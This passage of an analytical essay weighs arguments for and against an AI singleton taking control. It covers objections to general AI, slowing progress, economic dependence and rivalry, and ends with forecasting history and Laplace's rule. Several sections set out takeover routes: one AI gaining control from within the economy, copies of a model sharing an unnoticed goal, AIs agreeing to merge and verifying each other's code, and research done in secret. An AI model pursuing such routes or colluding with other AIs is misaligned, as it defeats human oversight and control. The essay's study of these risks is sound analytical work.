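2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
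4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F is sound. If we add to F the assumption that she is F, the resulting system, F′, is also sound. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it. Penrose went on to argue that consciousness must come from quantum processes.

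Most of the objections in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* target the claim that people can see that the system's Gödel sentence is true. That requires knowing that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley pointed out that people have similar limits. Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", though everyone else can see that it is true.

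Even if Lucas were right, an AI could still take over the world, because a system that can't prove one peculiar sentence about itself could win a war or buy up an economy. Lucas says he is not discussing "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". He accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect, and calls the question they can't answer trivial.

Recent mathematics shows how little this limit restricts machines in practice. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. In an earlier attempt described by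 Anthropic, Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but found a different new result. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no understanding. That may matter a great deal to mathematicians, but an AI can outcompete people without helping them understand its work.

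A broader argument comes from the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. General AI needs technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to copy the workings of the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Such a copy needs a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
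4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
5. So general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use turbulence as one example of a complex system. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition of their book (2025) keeps the core argument.

The computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the mathematics we know now isn't enough. He also doubts that general AI needs a perfect copy of the brain. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to be provably safe to be useful. It only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that nobody has even a rough model of how a parrot solves a new problem.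 But people can build things without such a model. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text without copying a brain, and they can't predict in detail what the finished system will do. So the second and third steps of Landgrebe and Smith's argument both look doubtful.

Developments since 2023 have made the argument harder to defend. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for general AI. Today's models converse fluently on almost any subject, and their proofs of open problems are hard to dismiss as repetition of their training material. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a self-improving machine would first have to persuade people to help it, but AI companies are already eager to help.

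Some of their claims still hold. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This theorem about the equations doesn't let anyone predict turbulence in detail. A mathematical proof also doesn't show that a machine could cope with an unfamiliar physical problem as well as a crow.

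Anyone who still thinks general AI is impossible should say in advance what would change their mind. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, within a week of the proof, that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Improvement will slow down

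Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then quickly go far beyond it, because growth usually slows. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing along the same curve, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up the difference by using far more money and labour. He thinks AI researchers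 would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

But harder ideas don't necessarily mean slower progress, because the effort that AI puts into research may grow too. The outcome depends on which grows faster:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = *r* / *e*

Here each doubling of capability needs *r* times as much research as the one before, and research effort grows by a factor of *e* with each doubling. If *r* is 1.5 and *e* is 2, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, then by the formula all the later ones happen within the next three years. If *r* is 3 and *e* is still 2, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

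The figures for chips allow a rough estimate of *r*. Capacity doubled about every two years, or 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If twice as much computing power meant twice as many AI researchers, research effort would grow much faster than the amount needed for each doubling. This famous example of declining productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided that AI can do all the work.

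Economic history offers similar support. Ideas presumably became harder to find over thousands of years too, but growth still sped up for most of that time. The usual explanation is that richer societies fed more people, who had more ideas. That feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because an economy could use its output to build computers that run more AI researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already allow for falling research productivity, and says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration. The long slowdown that Karnofsky's critic pointed out is still evidence against a new explosion.

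Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a computer program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making the rest infinitely fast makes the whole program only ten times faster. AI research similarly depends on mines, factories, power stations and experiments. Thorstad accepts that some of these may speed up, but doubts they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips are also approaching physical limits, since the smallest transistors he cites are about ten atoms across.

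He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But how much a linear gain matters depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess and Go, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. If control of the world depended on winning contests, linear progress could be enough to gain it.

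Thorstad accepts that his objections don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but they make a sudden takeover less likely. They are weaker against a slow takeover, although he points out that slower progress would give rivals more time to compete and people more time to react.

### Capability is spread across the economy

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps the tools to itself and uses each version to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and "take over the world". In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects the posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) discuss what it would take to believe that such a plan could work.

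The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what the century's most powerful invention could do long before most people, and had a skilled team working on tools that improved tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson explains this by arguing that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He sees no reason to expect a single AI, or a small team of AIs, to escape that need.

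Yudkowsky thinks the difference is how quickly a team's output adds to its own abilities. A computer mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no smarter, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can use the better reasoning immediately. The distinction is fair, but such an AI might still need insights from thousands of other people and machines.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Several can be checked against the AI industry.

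| Factor | Effect on the lead | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Widens it | Better AI helps with the next round of research |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | Unclear |
| Competitors can learn from one another | Narrows it | Close rivals stay within months of one another |
| Companies need supplies from one another | Narrows it | They depend on a few makers of advanced chips |
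| Authorities limit how much one company can win | Narrows it | Governments could step in, but perhaps too late |

He noted that one early form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while the gains from farming and industry were shared more widely. He attributed the wider sharing mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future. An AI that did its research in secret would weaken that reason for optimism.

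The philosopher Magnus Vinding questions whether one mind could ever be as capable as a civilisation. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it includes language, machines, factories and everything people learn from one another. In a passage that Kaj Sotala quotes in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Vinding says that thirty humans without these would have about as little power over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. An AI as clever as one person would therefore be far less capable than humanity as a whole.

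In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that self-improvement is not new. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design faster ones, yet its growth has slowed as it has become larger. Vinding thinks that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the highest efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double that efficiency only once or twice. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the same question as whether the economy can.

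Much of what keeps an economy running is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down, such as how to handle the controls on an oil rig. An AI that needed this knowledge would do better to trade with people than to attack them. J. Storrs Hall also argues from economics that an AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy the rest, because everyone else is improving while it improves itself.

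Sotala finds this argument compelling but thinks progress in AI has weakened it. Tacit knowledge is largely the ability to recognise patterns, which AI can learn from data, and companies can collect more data when it is profitable. DeepMind's AI made Google's data centres 15 per cent more power-efficient, and DeepMind's chief executive said the company might ask for extra sensors so that the system could save even more. Sotala expects businesses to reorganise around AI in this way, which would leave less and less knowledge only in people's heads.

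Depending on others also doesn't prevent anyone from ruling them, since dictators rely on other people for their food and telephones. Vadim Kosoy, a commenter on Sotala's post, suggests that an AI might join human society and rise through charisma and political skill. He adds that a group's abilities grow much more slowly than its size, because communication is slow and coordination is difficult. One well-organised AI might therefore be able to compete with far more people than its computing power would suggest.

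Hall imagines a different kind of takeoff, in which a community of AIs doubles roughly every seven months, growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade. If the AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, waiting an hour for a human would be like waiting six weeks, so they would soon prefer to deal with one another. Another commenter points out that factories and transport would still be slow, which should rule out a takeoff within minutes or days. People could lose control to such a community even if it never became a singleton.

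Hanson's and Vinding's arguments show that one AI in a laboratory is unlikely to suddenly outdo everyone else, but they are much weaker against the possibility that an AI could gain control from within the economy.

### Advanced AI will be many separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) suggests that AI could surpass people without any single superintelligent agent. Companies would develop separate services that write software, design chips or plan deliveries, and other services would help develop new ones. Together, these services could do any task a general AI could. Each service would have a limited job, so none would need long-term goals of its own, and there might be no agent that wanted to take over.

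One objection is that customers may prefer agents. Someone who wants to build a business would rather give the whole job to one system than connect fifty services and approve every step. A company that lets an AI make decisions can also act faster than a competitor that waits for a person. If so, competition would push developers to build agents, which Drexler thinks they could do without.

The evidence so far is mixed. The leading systems of 2026 are general models that write software, do mathematics and draft contracts, and developers increasingly let them work on long tasks as agents. This counts against the idea that each kind of work would need a separately developed AI. But companies still use these models much as Drexler described, by giving many separate copies limited jobs or dividing a large project among a team of agents.

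It is less clear whether such a team consists of many agents or one. A thousand copies of the same model may do a thousand different jobs and still share the same hidden goal. Developers could reduce this danger by using models from different companies and limiting what each copy can remember or do. Drexler's proposal describes a future that people could choose, so it makes an AI singleton less likely only to the extent that they choose it.

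### Rivals will block any leader

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, gives several reasons to expect lasting competition among powerful AIs. A leader can't shut down a project it doesn't know about, and keeping its own discoveries secret won't stop rivals from making similar ones independently.

Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb was not exploded until July 1945. Wu argues that rivals can use such a delay to prepare a defence, and that their task is easier because they only have to resist the leader, not dominate it.

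One weakness is that the rivals have to stop every takeover attempt. If they have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they stop twenty in a row is only about 36 per cent. A failed attempt may also teach the next leader what to avoid, and a successful one may leave nobody able to resist. Each of ancient China's seven major rival states had good reason to stop any other from conquering the rest, but by 221 BC Qin had conquered the other six.

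Some of the obstacles Wu describes would also hold back a leading AI's rivals. He calculates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, needed more than 164,000 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20. A shortage of electricity would slow down every AI, and it might even help the leader if the leader already owned most of the power stations.

AIs might also decide not to compete. If two systems expected a war to destroy much of what they both wanted, they might agree to share control and build a successor that served both their goals. That successor could become a singleton without defeating either of them. States find such agreements hard to trust, but AIs might be able to check each other's commitments by inspecting one another's code.

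Wu claims only that competition among several AIs is a real possibility, and expects it to last for a significant time, not forever. This is reasonable, because rivalry may well delay a singleton for a long time, and it makes one less likely as long as the rivals remain independent and roughly equal.

### No ruler can hold everything

An AI that gained control would still have to keep it, and the speed of light limits how quickly its orders could arrive. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. For an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, this would be like waiting about a minute. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, which would feel like two days to two weeks. European empires governed colonies with much longer delays. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a ruler on Earth could learn of a rebellion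 there only four years after it began. Such delays would make a singleton across many stars much harder to maintain, but would hardly hinder one on Earth.

Distant parts of a singleton could work without orders if they all had the same goals. But copies of an AI may change in different ways, so Wu is too confident when he assumes, even while arguing for competition, that the parts of one AI would share its interests so completely that "betrayal will never happen". An AI could limit these changes by checking its copies often and resetting any that had changed, but the copies would then adapt less well to local conditions. A large singleton might therefore have to choose between being flexible and being united.

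In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no central planner can collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it consists of passing details that only the people on the spot know. Prices let other people act on this knowledge without having it themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine.

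A singleton could leave markets alone, since a ruler can collect taxes without knowing how much tin a factory needs. Hidden threats are a more serious difficulty, because people planning a rebellion have reason to conceal it and market prices won't reveal it. An AI that watched everyone all the time might detect such plans, but it would need far more information than any government has had.

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eventually destroy any agency, whatever it did. The clearest candidate is the heat death of the universe, a final state in which nothing can process information. Another is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If any such threat exists, no agency can prevent every threat to its existence, so nothing could meet Bostrom's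 definition of a singleton, taken literally.

If its premise about physics is correct, this is a proof of impossibility, but it has almost no practical importance. An AI that ruled until the stars burned out would still have ruled for trillions of years. The definition of a universal inevitable threat excludes anything an agency brings about by choice, so a rival's attack can't count as one. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that anyone could overthrow an AI that had taken control.

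### Whether the arguments cover every route

If general AI were impossible, no AI singleton could form by any route. None of the other arguments would rule out every route on its own, although one may rule out a route that another leaves open.

| Route to an AI singleton | Main obstacles | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One AI improves itself and takes over within weeks | Bottlenecks and dependence on suppliers | A brief, modest lead might be enough |
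| One AI slowly outgrows the others | Rivals copy it or join forces against it | The rivals may fail to cooperate |
| Several AIs agree to act as one | They have different goals | They may prefer a deal to a war |
| Copies of one model come to run most of the economy | Customers can choose other models, and copies may drift apart | The copies may share a goal that nobody has noticed |
| People deliberately put one AI in charge | Political opposition | The AI needs no lead that it has won for itself |

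Slow growth makes it harder for one AI to dominate its rivals, because it gives them time to respond. An AI that tried to win control by outcompeting everyone would have to overcome both slow growth and active rivals. The combination is weakest if progress speeds up after the leader has found a way to keep its discoveries secret.

Agreements and deliberate transfers of power avoid most of these obstacles. Suppose the major powers, afraid of an AI arms race, signed a treaty and put one trusted AI system in charge of enforcing it. That system would not have to improve itself faster than its rivals or defeat them. It could leave the economy to the markets and rely on governments for whatever it needed. If it later became impossible to remove, it would be a singleton created with the help of the states best placed to stop it.

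## What past attempts at general AI show

For an AI singleton to arise, someone must first build general AI. People have tried since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field. For decades they failed, and sceptics often cite those failures as evidence that general AI will never arrive or is still far away. The strength of that evidence depends on why the attempts failed and how soon anyone should have expected success.

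### The main attempts

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon of the RAND Corporation wrote the General Problem Solver. Their earlier program, Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. They wanted the new program to solve any suitably described problem. O'Reilly's *GPS* calls this vision "grandiose".

The program compared the current situation with the goal and chose a move that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't make that move yet, making the move possible became a new goal. In the same way, a person might decide to drive to cover the distance to work, see that the car needs petrol, and make buying petrol the next goal.

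According to *A History of AI*, the program easily solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but many problems are harder to define, and it is harder to measure how close the program is to solving them. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. With ten possible moves at each step, there are a trillion twelve-step plans. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. Newell kept looking for a general account of the mind, and Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace his path from these early programs to a later system, Soar.

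Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that used many processors at once and worked by logical deduction, as a platform for future AI. The project advanced the study of parallel programming but failed commercially, partly because ordinary processors improved so fast that the specialised machines lost their advantage. Fear of falling behind Japan had meanwhile led the US Department of Defense to spend $1 billion on its own ten-year programme, which also aimed at machine intelligence.

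It is doubtful whether these projects should count as failed attempts at general AI. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and traced many old forecasts to their original sources. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which each applied hand-written rules to one narrow job. Some worked well. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

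In 1976 Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, an early attempt at a self-improving program, which used rules of thumb to change its own rules of thumb. The self-improvement was never sustained, and Lenat grew frustrated with how much knowledge he had to enter by hand. He decided that machines needed common sense first, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down in formal logic the common knowledge that people rarely state, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. By 2017 his staff had put well over a thousand person-years into it and entered about 24.5 million rules and facts. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became a general AI. Common-sense rules have endless exceptions, and language models later picked up much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

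*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 general AI projects and called this a lower bound. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72, in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from the wider search, which identified 70 projects that had already been active in 2017. Thirteen of those 70 had stopped by 2020.

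The methods varied widely. Cyc and Soar were still on the list, the Human Brain Project in Switzerland was trying to simulate a brain, and DeepMind and OpenAI were training systems on data. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, which was another brain project. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. About half the projects were in private companies, and none was a large government project.

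Fitzgerald and colleagues saw little change in the field between 2017 and 2020. Yet in the summer they were collecting their data, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. The leading models of 2026 come from OpenAI, Google (which owns DeepMind), and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. A count of projects therefore gives little warning of success, because only one method has to work. The dozens of other projects on the list show little more than that their own methods or budgets were not enough.

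### How general AI systems are in 2026

The same few models now do work that used to need separate programs or human specialists. Claude, which found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance, also writes software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biology models.

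Recent AI models do worse on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

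Whether general AI already exists therefore depends on how strictly one reads "the full range of intellectual tasks people do". Today's models can attempt nearly all of those tasks and beat the best people at some of them, but they can't yet replace a good researcher who has to decide what is worth finding out. Either way, they are far more general than anything Newell, Lenat or the Japanese engineers built.

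### Confident forecasts of success and failure

The Dartmouth organisers proposed in 1955 that ten people could make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time, because the organisers knew as much about computers as anyone alive. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

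| Forecast | How it fared |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Thirty years too early |
| Simon, 1960: within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion will come in about 1978 | Wrong, and by 1970 Good had moved the date to about 1994 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: within a generation people will have "substantially solved" the problem of AI | Wrong |
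| Mortimer Taube, 1961: computers can't translate, because translation needs intuition | Wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965: the AI methods of the time will soon run into trouble | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers may be close to their limit | Wrong |
| A US advisory committee, 1966: useful machine translation of scientific text is not in immediate prospect | Right |
| James Lighthill, 1973: the general-purpose robot is a mirage | Right about robots for decades, but general-purpose software arrived |

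The optimists' forecasts were bad, though not quite as bad as their reputation suggests. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage as his 1960 forecast, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as those in rough physical surroundings or those done face to face with others. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

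Dreyfus, a philosopher, had no background in computing, but he saw that the programs of the 1960s would struggle with ambiguous language, with context and with the unconscious processes people use to recognise things. Muehlhauser judges his criticism largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, but say he went too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and looked to non-digital machines for further progress. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and can now translate between languages. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, suggesting that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed in the style of the time. On that reading he was right, but his claim gives no reason to doubt later methods.

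The same thing happened with neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that very simple networks can't do certain tasks, and funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing. The proof was sound, but it did not apply to networks with many layers, such as today's leading models. Lighthill's report had a similar effect in Britain, where the government used it to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. His complaint that possibilities multiply too fast was a good reason to doubt the programs of 1973, but it is a much weaker objection to machines that learn which possibilities to ignore.

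The mathematician Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, did better than either camp, without claiming that machines would soon think or that they never would. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need machines whose components work in groups, with no single component having a function that is easy to describe. Neural networks are much like this, although they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1963 he said that research on simulated nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two.

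Forecasts that give dates for general AI have been poor as a group. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 of them from 1950 to 2012 and found them little better than guesses. Experts disagreed with one another as widely as non-experts did, and over a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. The collection may not be typical, because about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many long-range forecasts in general are too vague to score.

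Forecasts about particular abilities have done somewhat better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, mostly by assuming that computers would keep improving exponentially. When Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to check them, 42 per cent of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", a respectable result for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108, evidently overestimating his accuracy.

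Recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the forecast dates for tasks with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, but no machine could fold laundry as well as the best humans by the forecast date. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. But according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. It would have especially surprised anyone who had learned from the 1960s to discount every hopeful forecast. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits to making this kind of mistake about researchers who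 staked their careers on AI.

Dates are hard to predict partly because some goals need new ideas and not just more work. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as their example, asking how anyone could predict when somebody would prove it. Nobody predicted that an AI would find the proof in 2026. If overcoming the remaining weaknesses of today's models also takes a new idea, forecasts of when they will disappear deserve little trust, whether the predicted wait is two years or fifty.

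### What a run of failures proves

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way to turn a run of failures into a probability. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the probability that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these probabilities for the next *m* years cancels most of the terms and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so

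P(success within *m* years) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

In 1996, after 40 failed years since 1956, Laplace's rule of succession would have given a 30/71, or 42 per cent, chance of general AI by 2026. By this rule, four decades of failure are far from enough to rule out success in the next three.

The answer depends heavily on when one starts counting.

| Start of serious attempts | Failed years by 1996 | Chance of general AI by 2026 |
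|---|---|---|
| 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the handling of symbols | 346 | 8% |
| 1945, the first digital computer | 51 | 37% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 40 | 42% |
| 1984, the start of Cyc | 12 | 70% |

Using monthly instead of yearly trials barely changes the 1996 result, which becomes 43 per cent. But this choice, which doesn't reflect anything about AI, makes a big difference at the beginning. In 1956, the chance of success within ten years would have been 91 per cent with yearly trials and over 99 per cent with monthly ones.

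The choice of unit matters more if it measures effort instead of time. Suppose each doubling of the computing power behind the largest AI systems is a trial, and that it doubled every two years until 2012 and every six months afterwards. There would be 20 failed trials before 1996 and 36 more trials by 2026, which gives a 63 per cent chance, as forecast in 1996, of general AI by 2026. But the forecaster would have had to foresee the boom in spending. Counting years leaves out that boom and gives a year with a few hundred researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands.

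Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set out to repair the rule. This is the Open Philanthropy report behind the estimate of 8 per cent by 2036 that Karnofsky used. Laplace's rule gives 20 per cent for the same period, but it also implies a 50 per cent chance that researchers would succeed in their very first year. Ambitious projects hardly ever do. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first trial. If that is 1 in *N*, the simplest version of the formula becomes

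P(success within *m* years) = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule again.

| Chance of success in the first year | In 1996, chance by 2026 | In 2020, chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 42% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 8% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1.5% |

Davidson prefers about 1 in 300, after comparing AI with other things people have tried to do. For example, eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers reached took a median of 75 years, and mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He calls all these comparisons weak. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4 to 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, when he allowed for growth in the number of researchers and the use of computing power.

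His version also shows when failure is good evidence that general AI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was impossible. Under Laplace's rule, researchers would almost certainly have succeeded within 64 years if success were possible, so their failure would raise that probability to about 88 per cent. With a first-year chance of success of 1 in 300, they would probably have failed even if success were possible, and the probability would rise only to about 12 per cent. Sixty-four years of failure are therefore a serious problem for someone who shared Simon's optimism, but only weak evidence of impossibility for someone who always expected the work to take a century or more.

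Neither formula accounts for partial progress. A climber who has failed forty times to reach a summit, but got higher each time, has better prospects than one who has never left base camp. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence because he wanted a starting estimate that other evidence could then change. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists two estimates that use it. AI researchers' survey answers implied a chance of about 20 per cent by 2036, and a calculation based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain gave more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2055.

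A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects to the method itself, arguing that no attempt at general AI clearly counts as the "first trial", so its probability means nothing. This is a reasonable complaint about the exact figures, but it applies even more strongly to anyone who treats past failure as a strong argument without giving figures, because that argument also depends on how soon success should have come. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the broader criticism that Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines and promoted them over saner ones.

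The period since 1996 gives only one result, which is too little to choose between the formulas. If today's models count as general AI, that result favours Laplace's 42 per cent over the 8 per cent in the third row by a likelihood ratio of about 5. If they don't, it favours the 8 per cent by about 1.6. Today's models are much better evidence about the near future than either formula.

### From general AI to a singleton

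The failed projects are evidence about the first link only. None got far enough to show whether a general AI would pull ahead of its rivals, take control or keep it. Lenat's Eurisko is slightly relevant to self-improvement, but it depended on knowledge entered by hand, so it is a poor guide to models trained on much of what people have written.

If each of the five links starts with a probability of 50 per cent, success at the first raises the probability of a singleton only from about 3 to about 6 per cent, because the other four are still just as doubtful. People who wrongly said that machines would never hold a conversation or prove a deep theorem may still be right that no machine will rule the world.

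Applying Laplace's rule directly to the singleton doesn't help either. Counting the 70 years from 1956 to the end of 2025 as failures gives a 51 per cent chance of an AI singleton by the end of 2100. But the rule gives the same 51 per cent to anything else that hasn't happened since 1956, including a permanent worldwide end to AI research before any singleton forms. These two outcomes exclude each other, so they can't both be more likely than not. In nearly all of those 70 years, no AI existed that could have tried to take control, so they weren't really trials.

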